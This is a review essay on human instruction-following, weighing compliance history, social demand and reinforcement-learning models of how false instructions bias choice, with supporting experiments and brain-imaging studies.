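### Whether obedience makes behavior stronger

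Hayes and colleagues had treated past compliance as a source of competing consequences. Podlesnik and Chase thought instead that it strengthened instructed behavior, and that this was why a television comedy distracted their fully instructed students less.

The students in each matched pair earned within 35 cents an hour of each other, so more money in the laboratory cannot explain why the instructed students were harder to distract. Podlesnik and Chase contrasted the long history of reward for following instructions with the other students' brief history of doing sums for points.

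The second history may not have been brief. Everyone who has been to school has earned approval for adding numbers correctly, and a sum on a screen is close to an instruction to solve it. Both groups had that history, so it cannot explain the difference between them. The reminder on the instructed students' screens might explain it.

Podlesnik and Chase acknowledged that they had not shown that strength and insensitivity are the same thing, since they never changed the schedule. They proposed varying the rate of reward. If reward gives behavior its strength, rewarding the minimally instructed students more often should make them as hard to distract as the others, and rewarding the instructed students less often should make them easier to distract. A third experiment would test the role of compliance history more directly. Before the comedy began, the instructed students had received only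 accurate instructions about earning points as the requirement rose from one correct answer to three and then five. An experimenter could make those early instructions wrong for half of them. If a history of accurate instructions supplies the strength, the misinformed students should be easier to distract.

### A history that nobody recorded

Critics can object that a lifelong history of reward could explain any result. Supporters can attribute one student's persistence to a strong history of reward for obedience, and another's adjustment to a history of reward for thinking independently. Nobody can show that the explanation is wrong, because there is no record of either student's childhood.

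One response is to measure the effects of that history. Podlesnik and Chase cite a 1994 study in which Wulfert and co-workers gave people a questionnaire on personal rigidity. Both rigid and flexible people followed instructions that changed with the contingencies. When the instructions became inaccurate, the more rigid people were more likely to keep following them, which the researchers attributed to a history of compliance. Martínez-Carrillo and Ruiz selected volunteers partly by how strong a general tendency toward pliance they reported. Those with a strong tendency were more motivated both to follow rules and to earn points, so these motives conflicted once the rules stopped earning points.

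Harte and colleagues looked for signs that disobedience is unpleasant. Among students given the direct rule and 100 trials of practice, those who complied less after the reversal reported more stress on a questionnaire at the end. We would expect this if people had been punished for disobedience in the past. However, the experimenters tested 30 correlations in that experiment and found two significant ones, about as many as chance would produce. None of these measures shows where a person's tendency came from. Rigid people may obey because of how their parents raised them, or because they dislike changing course, whatever the reason.

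The experiments that manipulate history give a better answer to part of the objection. How readily people followed instructions depended on how accurate the instructions were and, less certainly, on how long the instructions had worked. So following instructions is at least partly learned behavior that responds to its consequences, a claim that these experiments could have contradicted.

Applying this to the standard test requires a larger inference. The experiments that manipulated people's track record with instructions varied only whether following them brought good results, which is the history behind tracking. None of them rewarded people for obedience as such, or punished them for disobeying when disobedience would have earned more. They therefore did not manipulate the history behind pliance, the part of the explanation that best fits the students who obeyed the alternating lights.

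People can learn within a session to disobey an unreliable instruction, so it is not clear why many years of reward for obeying should keep them following one in the slow-pressing experiment. A plausible answer is that people learn which instructions to trust in which situations. Their general history makes them start by obeying a stranger in a laboratory, and what happens there then adjusts their trust in that stranger. Much of the persistence would then depend on how much evidence against the instruction they meet. They should stop obeying once it has clearly failed several times, but continue where failures are rare or ambiguous, as they were for students who pressed slowly and went on earning points at the old rate.

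A direct test would reward compliance separately from accuracy. The experimenter could first pay one group for doing exactly what each instruction says, even when another action would work better, and pay a second group for choosing the better action. Both groups would then learn a new task from the same accurate instruction, and the task's contingency would later change without notice. If a history of reward for obedience causes persistence, the first group should persist longer, even among people who have tried the newly profitable behavior and can say what it earns. If people persist only because they miss the change, the groups should not differ once they have had equal contact with it. A different person would have to run the second task, because paying people to obey also shows them what the experimenter wants.

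## Do people persist because they think the experimenter expects it?

Paying people to follow instructions also shows them what the experimenter wants, which creates social pressure to comply. This pressure differs from a history of being rewarded for following instructions, which people bring with them to every laboratory. It comes from the situation and depends on who gave the instruction, how firmly they gave it, who will see the results and what the task seems to be for.

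The effect of the situation depends partly on a person's history, since approval probably matters to adults because of what has followed it in the past. But an experimenter can randomly assign people to work alone or in company, or to read a command or a suggestion. The groups' histories are then alike on average, so a reliable difference in their behavior must come from the situation. Finding no difference is less informative, because people with a lifelong habit of obedience may obey even when nobody is watching.

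### Volunteers who want to help

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) gave the name "demand characteristics" to the cues volunteers use to infer an experiment's hypothesis. Orne thought that most volunteers want to be good subjects and so behave as the hypothesis predicts.

Orne looked for a task so tedious that people would refuse to continue. Volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away their watches, told them to keep working and left the room. The experimenter gave up waiting for them to stop after five and a half hours. In another version, a card told volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They still worked for hours, and many said afterwards that they had thought it was a test of endurance.

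Nobody was watching these people, so social demand does not require an observer. Believing that someone has a reason for the task may be enough. Haas describes a similar result with schedules, in which people told to press at particular rates continued for two or three hours although no press earned anything.

An experimenter's instruction also conveys information. Most people would say they wouldn't pick a penny out of fuming nitric acid with bare fingers, but an investigator who tells them to do it, and plainly expects them to, implies that it is safe. Likewise, a student told to press slowly may trust the experimenter and assume that pressing slowly has a purpose the points do not reflect. This is not quite the same as trying to please the experimenter.

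Demand effects can also look like learning. In a well-known procedure, an experimenter paired items from one list with spoken words from another, and people's ratings of the items seemed to change. Page (1969) found that the ratings depended more on whether people had realized what the experimenter wanted than on whether they had noticed the pairings, and concluded that they had been cooperating. In *The good-subject effect*, a confederate told 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before they began. They tended to confirm it, but how much depended on their attitude toward the experiment or the experimenter.

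Most volunteers in experiments on instructions aren't told the hypothesis, and they could reasonably guess that the experimenter is studying obedience, learning or patience. Researchers therefore need to change the social setting and see whether people follow instructions more or less.

### With and without an observer

The simplest change is to put an observer in the room. *Effects of Monitoring and Verbal Praises on Instruction-Following* (do Carmo, Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Barrett, Deitz, Gaydos and Quinn (1987) in which 20 students entered sequences on four arrow keys. At first, any sequence earned a reward, and the students began repeating sequences. Then a sequence earned a reward only if it differed from the previous ten, and the screen told the students to vary their sequences. In the last phase, any sequence earned a reward again, but the instruction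 to vary remained. Students with an observer in the room varied their sequences more in this phase than students working alone.

Kroger-Costa and Abreu-Rodrigues (2012) found a similar effect in the experiment that comes closest to separating demand from history. Two groups of students first worked on schedules with inaccurate instructions, so nothing in the laboratory had taught them that following instructions would be reinforced. They then moved to a fixed-interval schedule with an instruction that called for fast pressing. The students who had the experimenter present pressed faster than those who worked alone, whose low, efficient rates were much like those of a group that never received instructions. An audience can also make people more active, so the observed students might have pressed faster without any wish to obey. That would explain Barrett and co-workers' result less naturally,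 because their observed students varied their sequences as instructed rather than simply responding faster.

Other experimenters have found little or no effect of an observer. Albuquerque and colleagues (2004) gave 12 children a matching task, and ten stopped following inaccurate instructions whether or not someone was watching. Ramos and colleagues (2015) had students work on two alternating interval schedules, one with an observer and one without, and the students followed the instructions equally on both. Donadeli and Strapasson (2015) found that an observer did not keep students following an inaccurate instruction in a matching task. In a master's thesis from São Paulo, *Efeito de variáveis sociais na persistência do seguimento de regras*, Alves (2023) gave four people an inaccurate rule for choosing between a wait that grew longer and a fixed wait of 60 seconds. Three followed the rule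 at first but soon stopped, even while someone monitored them.

| Experiment | What following the inaccurate instruction cost | Effect of an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and co-workers | Effort | More following |
| Kroger-Costa and Abreu-Rodrigues | Effort | More following |
| Ramos and co-workers | Little or nothing | None, as students followed in both conditions |
| Albuquerque and co-workers | Rewards | None |
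| Donadeli and Strapasson | Rewards | Not enough to keep people following |
| Alves | Rewards | Not enough to keep people following |
| do Carmo and colleagues | Most of the rewards | None |

An observer made a difference only where people lost no rewards by obeying. There were only seven experiments, and they differed in many other ways, but the pattern makes sense if an observer's silent presence adds a weak consequence. People will press a little faster or vary their sequences to satisfy someone sitting beside them, but most will not keep losing rewards to do so.

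The experiment by do Carmo and colleagues had a stricter design, because each person worked both with and without an observer. Twelve Brazilian students pressed a button in two five-minute parts, and a press always earned a point only after a five-second pause. They read aloud a written instruction that was wrong: "You must press the button rapidly to gain points." The experimenter sat beside the student during one part and left the room during the other. For half of the students, she also praised rapid pressing during the observed part, saying things like "very good!" and "perfect!"

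Without praise, the observer made no lasting difference. Of the six unpraised students, one pressed rapidly throughout, one did so for six sessions, three stopped sooner, and one never followed the instruction. Praise made three of the other six press faster during the observed part of early sessions. Three of the praised students never adjusted, compared with one of the unpraised students, but a difference this large would often arise by chance in groups of six.

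However, the unobserved part was not really private. The same experimenter presented the instruction again before each part, and students could assume that the computer was counting their presses. The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding an observer to an existing social demand, but does not show how people would behave without that demand.

Donadeli and Strapasson found a stronger effect when the observer also reprimanded students for departing from the instruction, with reminders such as "Remember that I asked you to click on Diagonal 1." Students then kept following the instruction even though it was inaccurate. The reprimand both mildly punished students and repeated the instruction, so either could have been responsible. Ordinary experiments on instructions contain no reprimands, so volunteers would have to imagine them for the same effect to occur.

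### When nobody can know what the instruction was

A better way to remove social demand is to make sure that nobody else knows what a person has been told. Hayes, Rosenfarb, Wolf, Zettle and others used this method in the 1980s to study therapy techniques in which people learn things to say to themselves, for example to cope with pain or, for children, with fear of the dark. In the public version, the experimenter knew which statement a person had received, while in the private version the person believed that nobody knew.

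According to Haas's summary of the results, coping statements, modeling, goal setting and rewarding oneself all worked much better in public than in private, and self-instructions did not work at all in private. The statements had the same words in both versions, so if they helped because of their content, they should have helped equally. They seem to have helped because someone else could compare people's behavior with what they were supposed to be telling themselves.

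Because these studies hold both history and wording constant, they are the clearest evidence that instructions can work through social demand. But unlike the standard test, they didn't require anyone to abandon a once-accurate instruction after the conditions for reward changed. Social demand could also have affected some of the outcomes directly, because someone who knows the experimenter is waiting for a treatment to work may endure pain or darkness for longer.

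The same method could be used in the standard test. Each student would draw a sealed card that either gave an accurate instruction about how fast to press or said nothing about speed. The experimenter would not know which card the student had drawn, and the computer would store the results without a name. Students would also have to believe that the experimenter could not identify their card or their results. If instructed students then adjusted as readily as the others, social demand would explain most of the effect. If they still adjusted more slowly, other explanations would have to account for the remaining difference.

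Researchers can also vary the pressure by changing how an instruction is worded. Miller, Hirst and Kaplan (2014), in *Effects of Mands on Instructional Control*, compared directive and non-directive instructions in a laboratory simulation. ("Mand" is Skinner's word for speech such as commands and requests.) When following the instructions earned less reinforcement, the group given directive instructions followed them more than the other group did. This agrees with the finding by Kissi, Hughes and colleagues that a request produced more persistence than advice. A social-demand account predicts both results because a directive makes the speaker's wishes clearer, though the wording might also work by evoking people's history of complying with such speech.

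### Telling people that they are breaking the rule

Haas made the demand explicit without putting an observer in the room. Sixty people at the University of Nevada moved a circle through a grid by pressing two keys. When a blue rectangle was on the screen, a press counted only after a six-second pause, and most groups read beforehand that slow pressing was best. After 32 minutes, every press made while the blue rectangle was showing began to count, so pressing quickly would earn many times more points.

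Four groups also received messages on the screen every two minutes, from before the change until 32 minutes after it. Two groups received accurate messages about whether they were following the rule given at the start of the session. The other two always received a message that they were following it. One group in each pair also saw how many points they had earned in the last two minutes. The table shows the average number of presses per two minutes under the blue rectangle after the change.

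| Group (ten people each) | While messages continued | After messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No advice about speed | 202 | 253 |
| Instruction only | 174 | 216 |
| Instruction and accurate messages | 148 | 204 |
| Instruction and messages that were always favorable | 179 | 211 |
| Instruction, accurate messages and points earned | 88 | 124 |
| Instruction, favorable messages and points earned | 154 | 211 |

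Only the accurate messages that included points had a clear effect. By Haas's criterion, seven of the ten people who received them were insensitive to the change, compared with at most two of ten in any other group. They continued to press more slowly after the messages stopped.

A failure to detect that breaking the rule earned more points is a poor explanation for this result. People who sped up read, in effect, that they had broken the rule and earned far more points than usual, yet some of them slowed down again. Haas suggested that the notice of disobedience changed the meaning of a high score from a success to evidence of having done wrong.

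That interpretation came after the results, and the experiment only partly supports the social-demand explanation. If people want to do what the experimenter expects, telling them they are breaking the rule should be enough to slow them down, but accurate messages without points had no reliable effect. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest. In the simplest comparison of pressing rates, the unusual group differed reliably only from the group without advice. It differed from most of the other groups once Haas adjusted for how soon each person had met the new contingency.

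People who received only an instruction adjusted about as well as those who had no advice, a reminder of how much the basic effect depends on the task. Haas had also excluded 39 people who failed to earn a point on each of the original schedules in the first 20 minutes.

### What a point is worth

Each point in Haas's experiment gave participants one chance at two $20 prizes. Based on the rates of pressing, a typical participant must have earned roughly 400 points. If all 99 people who completed the experiment earned that many, there were about 40,000 chances at a total of $40, and each point was worth about a tenth of a cent. After the change, the group that saw accurate messages with points earned about 170 fewer points under the blue rectangle than the group with only an instruction, so obedience cost them an average of about 17 cents each.

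An adult might well give up 17 cents to avoid three-quarters of an hour of mild disapproval, or to feel that they were doing the experiment properly. Many experiments offer even less. Kissi and colleagues found that 18 of the 21 experiments in their review used points as consequences, and only ten of those 18 let people exchange the points for money. An animal in a schedule experiment is usually hungry and works for food, whereas a student who has come for course credit receives it whatever their score.

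A student who knows that pressing faster would earn more points, but presses slowly to satisfy the experimenter, is insensitive only to the points. The student has still learned how to earn them, just as an employee who turns down a dollar to avoid annoying the boss still understands money's value.

If people choose to keep following instructions because they think the experimenter expects it, their choice should depend on how much they lose by it, as it seemed to for Galizio's volunteers. But Donadeli and Strapasson varied the size of the rewards in their matching task and found no effect on how students behaved.

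Low stakes don't explain everyone's persistence either. In the experiment by do Carmo and colleagues, a point was worth nearly three US cents, and someone who pressed every five seconds could earn about 34 cents a minute. The four students who never adjusted gave up at least $2.50 in every ten-minute session. Three of them were receiving praise, which might have been worth that much to them. They may also never have paused long enough to learn what pausing would earn, in which case they weren't choosing between money and approval.

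### Persisting alone and disobeying in company

People still persist when they work alone, which they should not do if persistence depended on an observer. In the review by Kissi and colleagues, the experimenter's presence or absence was reported for only seven experiments, and the experimenter was absent in five of them. Haas's participants were alone too. A defender of the social-demand explanation can reasonably answer that these people knew someone would look at their results, as Orne's volunteers must have assumed when they were left with their sheets of digits. If so, having the experimenter leave the room is not a strong test of the explanation.

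Disobedience in front of an observer is harder to explain. Most of the children studied by Albuquerque and co-workers, most of the students studied by do Carmo and colleagues, and the people Alves monitored stopped following an inaccurate instruction, even though the person who wanted them to follow it might be sitting nearby. Any pressure they felt to obey influenced them less than the rewards they were losing.

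But it is not always obvious what the experimenter wants. The students in do Carmo and colleagues' experiment read "Your goal is to earn as many points as you can" before they read the instruction to press rapidly, and that instruction presented rapid pressing as a way to gain points. A student who discovered that slow pressing earned more could disobey the specific instruction and still do what the experimenter had asked. Shimoff and Matthews's students had a similar general goal. In such experiments, a wish to please the experimenter could make one student persist and another adjust.

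This ambiguity may be why reprimands had an effect that silent observation did not. Students learned from a reprimand which of the two requests the observer cared about. But Haas's accurate messages gave much the same information, and they made no reliable difference without the points.

Asking participants afterwards what they thought the experimenter wanted may not resolve the ambiguity, since someone who has just lost money by persisting may offer obedience as an excuse. *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) discusses the alternative of asking people who have not taken part. The experimenter shows them the equipment and instructions, describes what would happen, and asks how they think a participant is supposed to behave. For the slow-pressing experiment, these people could read the general goal and the instruction to press slowly, then learn that faster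 pressing had begun to earn more. If most thought the experimenter would now want participants to speed up, a wish to please would be an unlikely reason for pressing slowly.

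## Do instructions change what people learn from outcomes, or only what they choose?

If a student presses slowly only to please the experimenter, the instruction has changed what the student does but not what they have learned. If instructions instead weaken the effect of consequences, the student has experienced the new outcomes but learned too little from them. The student presses slowly in both cases, so researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations from a record of the pressing.

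Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by writing each as a set of equations and testing which set best predicts each choice a person makes. They use simpler tasks than pressing a key on a schedule. A person repeatedly picks one of several symbols or decks of cards, each with its own odds of reward, after reading or hearing that one of them is best.

### The basic equation

Most of these models come from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how to learn from reward. The model gives each option a value, which is a running estimate of what the option pays, and updates it after each choice:

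new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in parentheses is the prediction error, the difference between what the person received and what they expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far a single outcome moves an option's estimated value. Suppose an option has a value of 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1. If the person chooses it and receives 1, its value rises to 0.64, and if they receive nothing, it falls to 0.54. The values of the other options stay the same because the person has not seen their outcomes.

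Another equation turns values into choices. In the usual version, called softmax, people mostly pick the option with the higher value but sometimes pick another, especially when the values are close.

The basic equation can already express the detection explanation. In Shimoff and Matthews's slow-pressing experiment, the instruction only had to start the student at the slow pace. For a student who kept to that pace after the change, the prediction error still averaged zero, so the value of slow pressing stayed the same. The value of fast pressing also stayed the same because the student never tried it.

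### Four places for an instruction

An instruction could also affect the equations directly, in at least four ways.

| Effect of the instruction | What changes in the model |
|---|---|
| High starting value | The instructed option starts with a high value, and learning is normal from then on |
| Outcome bonus | Every outcome of the instructed option counts as slightly better than it was |
| Unequal weighting | The learning rate for the instructed option is higher after gains than after losses |
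| Override | Learning is normal, but the instructed option gets an advantage at the moment of choice |

An invented example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the instructed option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise gives nothing, and the person knows the alternative is worth 0.5. The instruction sets its option's starting value to 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The person always picks the option with the higher expected value.

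If the instruction changes only the starting value, the expected value after *n* choices is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.51 after nine choices and 0.48 after ten, so the person switches after the tenth.

With a bonus of 0.2 on every outcome, the value falls toward 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the person switches after 18 choices. With a bonus above 0.3, the value never falls below 0.5, and the person never abandons the instruction.

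With unequal weighting, the value settles where the average increase from gains equals the average decrease from losses. Losses are four times as common as gains here, so the value stays above 0.5 if each gain counts more than four times as much as each loss. If each gain counts six times as much, the value settles at 0.6.

Under an override, the learned value of the instructed option still falls toward 0.2, which is accurate. But if the person adds 0.4 to that value when choosing, the option still looks better than the alternative.

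| Effect of the instruction | Learned value after long experience | Value used in choosing | If the effect then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Switches after three more choices |
| Gains weighted six times as heavily | 0.6 | 0.6 | Switches after three more choices |
| Override of 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Switches at once |

These figures describe the average course of learning. A run of bad luck could push the option's value below 0.5 for a particular person, and someone who always chose the option with the higher value would then never return to it. Only a bonus above 0.5 rules this out, because even an unrewarded choice would then count for more than the alternative.

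The claim that instructions weaken consequences differs slightly from each of the four. In its simplest form, it means that instructions lower the learning rate for every outcome of the instructed option. Halving the rate in the example delays the switch from the tenth choice to the twentieth but does not prevent it. Unequal weighting is more selective because it weakens only the outcomes that contradict the instruction. It also differs from blocking, which Collins, Kruschke and colleagues (2011) did not find when people received advice and non-social cues together.

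### A false statement about a symbol

Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, used a choice task to study a question from research on rule-governed behavior. Participants read a false statement that a particular symbol was the most, or the least, likely to be rewarded, then chose between symbols with different probabilities of reward. Their choices followed the statement despite the outcomes they experienced.

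Doll and colleagues simulated two brain circuits that could produce this. Both include the striatum, a deep brain region that learns gradually from reward, and the prefrontal cortex, which can represent a rule as soon as a person hears it. In one circuit, the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus train the striatum to overvalue the instructed symbol. In the other, the striatum learns the true odds, but the rule overrides it when the person chooses. Both simulations reproduced the main behavior. They then fitted simpler equations to people's choices, and the best-fitting one used unequal weighting, which they called a confirmation bias. Doll, Hutchison and Frank (2011), in *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*, reached the same conclusion.

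A later replication, *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill, 2018), suggests the opposite. Participants saw six symbols in three fixed pairs (A with B, C with D, and E with F), and the first symbol in each pair was correct more often. D and F were equally likely to be correct, but while D was on the screen, participants read, "This symbol has the best chance of being correct." They then made 240 choices with feedback, 80 of them between C and D. In a test phase without feedback, they chose between the symbols in every possible pair.

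E and F were exactly as hard to tell apart as C and D, so each person's choices between E and F show how well that person learned without a false instruction. Tardiff and colleagues analyzed 103 people, after excluding 23 who failed to learn the uninstructed pairs or missed too many trials. Their regression estimates imply that a typical participant chose the better symbol about 66% of the time from E and F, but about 43% of the time from C and D. In the test phase, the odds of choosing D over F were nearly five to one.

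Lack of contact with the outcomes cannot explain this. A typical participant must have chosen C about 35 times and D about 45 times, and saw an outcome each time. Participants learned from these outcomes, since their choices between C and D improved throughout training.

Tardiff and colleagues compared four models, including one with an override of fixed size and one with an override that lasts until the person is confident that the instructed symbol pays off less than half the time. In the invented example, someone who wanted three standard deviations of confidence would give up the instructed symbol after about 19 choices. The table shows each model's score on a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better.

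| Model | Choices with feedback | Test without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of the instruction | 27,706 | 10,129 |
| Unequal weighting for the instructed symbol | 27,626 | 9,756 |
| Override until confident | 27,630 | 10,321 |
| Fixed override | 27,392 | 9,433 |

The fixed override fitted best in both phases, though its lead during training was less clear than the scores alone would indicate. Tardiff and colleagues estimated that during training the fixed override best described about 40% of people and the confidence-based one about 36%. In the test phase, they estimated that the fixed override best described 82%.

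The preference for D over F in the test phase fits an override as well as it fits distorted learning. Nobody had told the participants that the statement about D no longer applied, so they could have learned D's true odds and still preferred it because they trusted the statement. Researchers designed the test phase as a purer measure of what the striatum has learned, and the two earlier papers took their results from it as evidence of unequal weighting.

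### Advice that keeps paying a bonus

Biele, Rieskamp and Gonzalez (2009), in *Computational models for the combination of advice and individual learning*, ran two experiments in which some participants received good or bad advice from other people before choosing repeatedly among several options. The researchers compared a model of individual learning with five models that included the advice, one of them Bayesian. The outcome-bonus model did best, correctly predicting that people would follow the advice at first, then explore, and finally return to the recommended option. A high starting value has trouble explaining the return because it can only wear off, whereas a bonus raises the recommended option's value again whenever the person tries it.

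In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues, 2011), 21 people made 168 choices among four decks of cards while in a brain scanner. Two decks were equally good and the other two equally bad. Beforehand, each person received a form on which an earlier participant had marked a recommended deck. The people receiving advice knew that their adviser had done the same task and would earn more if they did well. Sixteen of the 21 received good advice.

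Participants chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and an otherwise identical deck 21.5% of the time. The preference lasted for the whole experiment, although they read the advice only once. By one criterion, a model that added a bonus to outcomes from the recommended deck was about 40 times as likely as a model in which people ignored the advice. Models in which the bonus grew after good advice and shrank after bad advice did not clearly improve on a model with a constant bonus.

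The evidence against the starting value is weaker at the level of individual participants. The bonus model did better than the alternatives for an average of 62% to 64% of participants, depending on the criterion, and the starting-value model did better for 58% to 60%. A model with both did best by one criterion, and Biele and colleagues used that model to analyze the scans.

In simulations, learners with a permanent bonus usually earned more than learners with a high starting value, even when half of the advice was bad. After good advice, the bonus kept the learner on a good option. After bad advice, the high starting value kept the learner on a bad option until the false expectation had worn off, while a modest bonus did less harm. Learners with the bonus earned less only when the task was hard and the bonus was large enough to make a bad option look better than a good one, as in the invented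 example above.

Biele and colleagues suggest that following advice may have become rewarding in itself because it usually leads to good outcomes. Their equation would then express the compliance-history explanation, with the bonus representing the value that following instructions has gained through past rewards.

### Why the winning models disagree

The two research groups favor different models, but they did not compare the same set of models. Tardiff and colleagues did not include a model with an outcome bonus. The alternatives Biele and colleagues describe for the scanner experiment all change starting values or outcomes, and none is a fixed override.

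The omission matters because the two models predict nearly the same choices. One adds a bonus *b* to every outcome of the instructed option, and the other adds *b* only when choosing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first model raises the option's learned value by *b* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) after *n* choices of it, which is 88% of *b* after 20 choices. The models' predictions therefore differ mainly at the start and after the instruction loses its force. Tardiff and colleagues have good evidence that a constant advantage describes people better than unequal weighting does, but less evidence that the advantage does not affect learning.

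Another difficulty is that people can weight gains and losses unequally without an instruction. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) describes people who learned more from gains than from losses although nobody had recommended an option. In one experiment, the more biased half of the participants had an average bias equivalent to weighting gains about seven times as heavily as losses, well above the factor of four that makes persistence permanent in the invented example. An instruction might then only have to determine which option a person tries first, and an ordinary bias would keep them choosing it. Tardiff and colleagues' basic model allowed for different learning rates after gains and losses, but it gave every symbol the same starting value, so it did not test this combination.

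Unequal weighting also has newer support from outside choice tasks. In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (2026), people judged their own pain, another person's pain and mental effort, with information from others about what to expect. In all three tasks, they learned more from experiences that agreed with their expectations than from those that disagreed. Unlike a win or a loss, however, the feelings they were learning to predict may themselves have been open to suggestion.

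### Hiding the advice on some trials

A more recent experiment comes closer to separating learning from choice. Pereg, Hertz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking*, had 153 people choose between two of four cards on each trial. A computerized "teacher" recommended a card every time, but participants saw the recommendation on only 60% of trials. They chose the recommended card 66% of the time when they saw the advice and 48% when they did not. People who followed the advice more than others on one day tended to do so the next day too.

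The best-fitting model combined what people had learned about the card with what they had learned about the teacher. With the estimated parameters, it is roughly:

value of the recommended card = 0.7 × the card's own value + 0.3 × the learned value of following the teacher + 0.2

The 0.2 is a fixed advantage, regardless of how good the advice has been, and it is sizable when a card pays either 0 or 1. People followed advice more on their first trial with a new teacher, before they could have learned anything about the teacher's accuracy. Removing either the fixed advantage or the learned value of the teacher made the model predict choices noticeably worse. *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (2025) also models people as learning separately about the advice and the cards, then combining the two.

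This fits the distinction between tracking and pliance fairly well. The learned value of the teacher is tracking, since it rises and falls with the teacher's record. The fixed advantage looks more like pliance, but it could equally be a general trust in teachers. When Pereg and colleagues replaced the teacher with a lottery wheel, the advice had less influence, which suggests part of the effect is social. People still followed the wheel to some extent, so a wish to please the teacher probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though they may have been trying to please the experimenter.

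The 48% figure does not rule out a lasting effect of advice on learning, because the teacher's choice on a hidden trial could differ from its earlier advice about the same cards. Testing for such an effect would require checking whether people prefer cards the teacher recommended earlier more than those cards' past rewards would explain. In all of Pereg and colleagues' main models, the cards' own values followed the basic equation, so the comparison assumed that advice does not distort those values.

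Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, reached a different conclusion for imitation. As Pereg and colleagues describe it, seeing a demonstrator choose an option acts like a small reward and directly raises the option's value, if the demonstrator has proved competent. Such an effect would continue after the demonstrator is gone. It is still unclear whether a verbal instruction can make something valuable in the same way, and *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) treats this as a possible addition to the known ways people acquire new goals.

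### Evidence from the brain

If instructions distort learning, the brain's response to an outcome should depend on whether the person was following an instruction. Biele and colleagues found that the septal area and part of the left caudate, in the striatum, responded more strongly to both gains and losses when people had followed the advice than when they had ignored it, as an outcome bonus would predict.

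In two other reward regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, responses to both gains and losses were closer to baseline after people followed advice. This looks more like a weakening of consequences than an amplification. As Biele and colleagues acknowledge, participants chose when to follow the advice, so those trials may have differed in other ways. With 21 participants, the result supports the bonus but could not establish it alone.

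Other brain-scanning studies mostly report weaker learning signals. Li, Delgado and Phelps (2011), in *How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning*, found that people who knew the odds from instructions chose better and showed weaker learning-related responses to feedback. This fits the idea that instructions reduce the effect of consequences. But these instructions were true, and a sensible learner who already knows the odds would pay less attention to wins and losses because there is nothing left to learn from them.

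Doll, Hutchison and Frank looked for genetic evidence of where in the brain an instruction has its effect. They found that a variant of COMT, a gene that affects how quickly the prefrontal cortex breaks down dopamine, predicted how long people persisted with a false instruction. Variants that affect dopamine in the striatum predicted how much people's learning exaggerated outcomes that agreed with the instruction and neglected those that did not. These results suggest that the rule comes from the prefrontal cortex and distorts learning in the striatum.

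Tardiff and colleagues only partly replicated the COMT result. When they compared carriers of the variant with everyone else, as the earlier researchers had, they found no difference in training. The effect appeared only in the 15 people with two copies. Seven of these people also had a particular variant of a gene that affects dopamine in the striatum, and all seven chose D over F every time, which is striking but based on very few people. The researchers also passed a weak current through the scalp over the prefrontal cortex, in the direction thought to increase its activity. This slowed adjustment early in training but had no overall effect.

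In a small study, *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (2022), 48 patients with schizophrenia were less biased by a false instruction than 38 healthy people, and therefore did better on that part of the task. The researchers attributed this to weaker communication between the prefrontal cortex and the striatum. But both circuits that Doll and colleagues simulated depend on this communication, so weakening it would reduce the bias whether the instruction distorts learning or overrides it.

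Researchers lack a measure of learned value that does not depend on choice. Prentis, Tardiff and Thompson-Schill proposed one in *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis*. Between rounds of learning, participants would make simple visual judgments about the symbols that have nothing to do with their value. If symbols with similar values come to produce similar activity in the visual cortex, the scans could show whether participants' brains treat a symbol they were falsely told was good as good or bad.

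### What should happen when the instruction is withdrawn

Withdrawing the instruction should also separate the models, since it is the point at which their predictions differ most.

| Effect of the instruction | Explanation it fits best | Prediction after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| High starting value | Difficulty detecting the change | Little effect, because experience has already corrected the value of whatever the person tried |
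| Outcome bonus | Compliance history | Persistence until new outcomes correct the inflated value |
| Unequal weighting | Weaker effect of consequences | Persistence until new outcomes correct the inflated value |
| Override | Social demand, or compliance history as a competing reward | An immediate switch, if the person has tried the alternative |

The students who changed their pressing as soon as Hayes and colleagues turned off the alternating lights behaved as an override predicts. The condition that a person has already tried the alternative also matters, because an override can limit which outcomes they experience. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (2021), a survey of methods for training artificial agents and robots, describes "decision biasing," in which advice changes the agent's choice but none of its internal variables. The agent still learns only from the actions that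 the advice leads it to take. An override can therefore keep a person from learning about untried actions without distorting what they do learn, as may have happened to the students who saw only one light.

Withdrawing the instruction is not a clean test, however. Removing a reminder may not end the instruction's effect. Biele and colleagues' participants had only their memory of one form, yet the bonus seems to have lasted through all 168 choices. Announcing that the instruction no longer applies has the opposite problem, because the announcement itself may change learned values. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), people learned which of two cues came before something unpleasant. When the experimenters told them that the cues had swapped roles, responses in the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex reversed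 before anyone had experienced the new arrangement. So even if people switch immediately after an announcement, the instruction may still have distorted their learning, and the announcement may then have corrected it.

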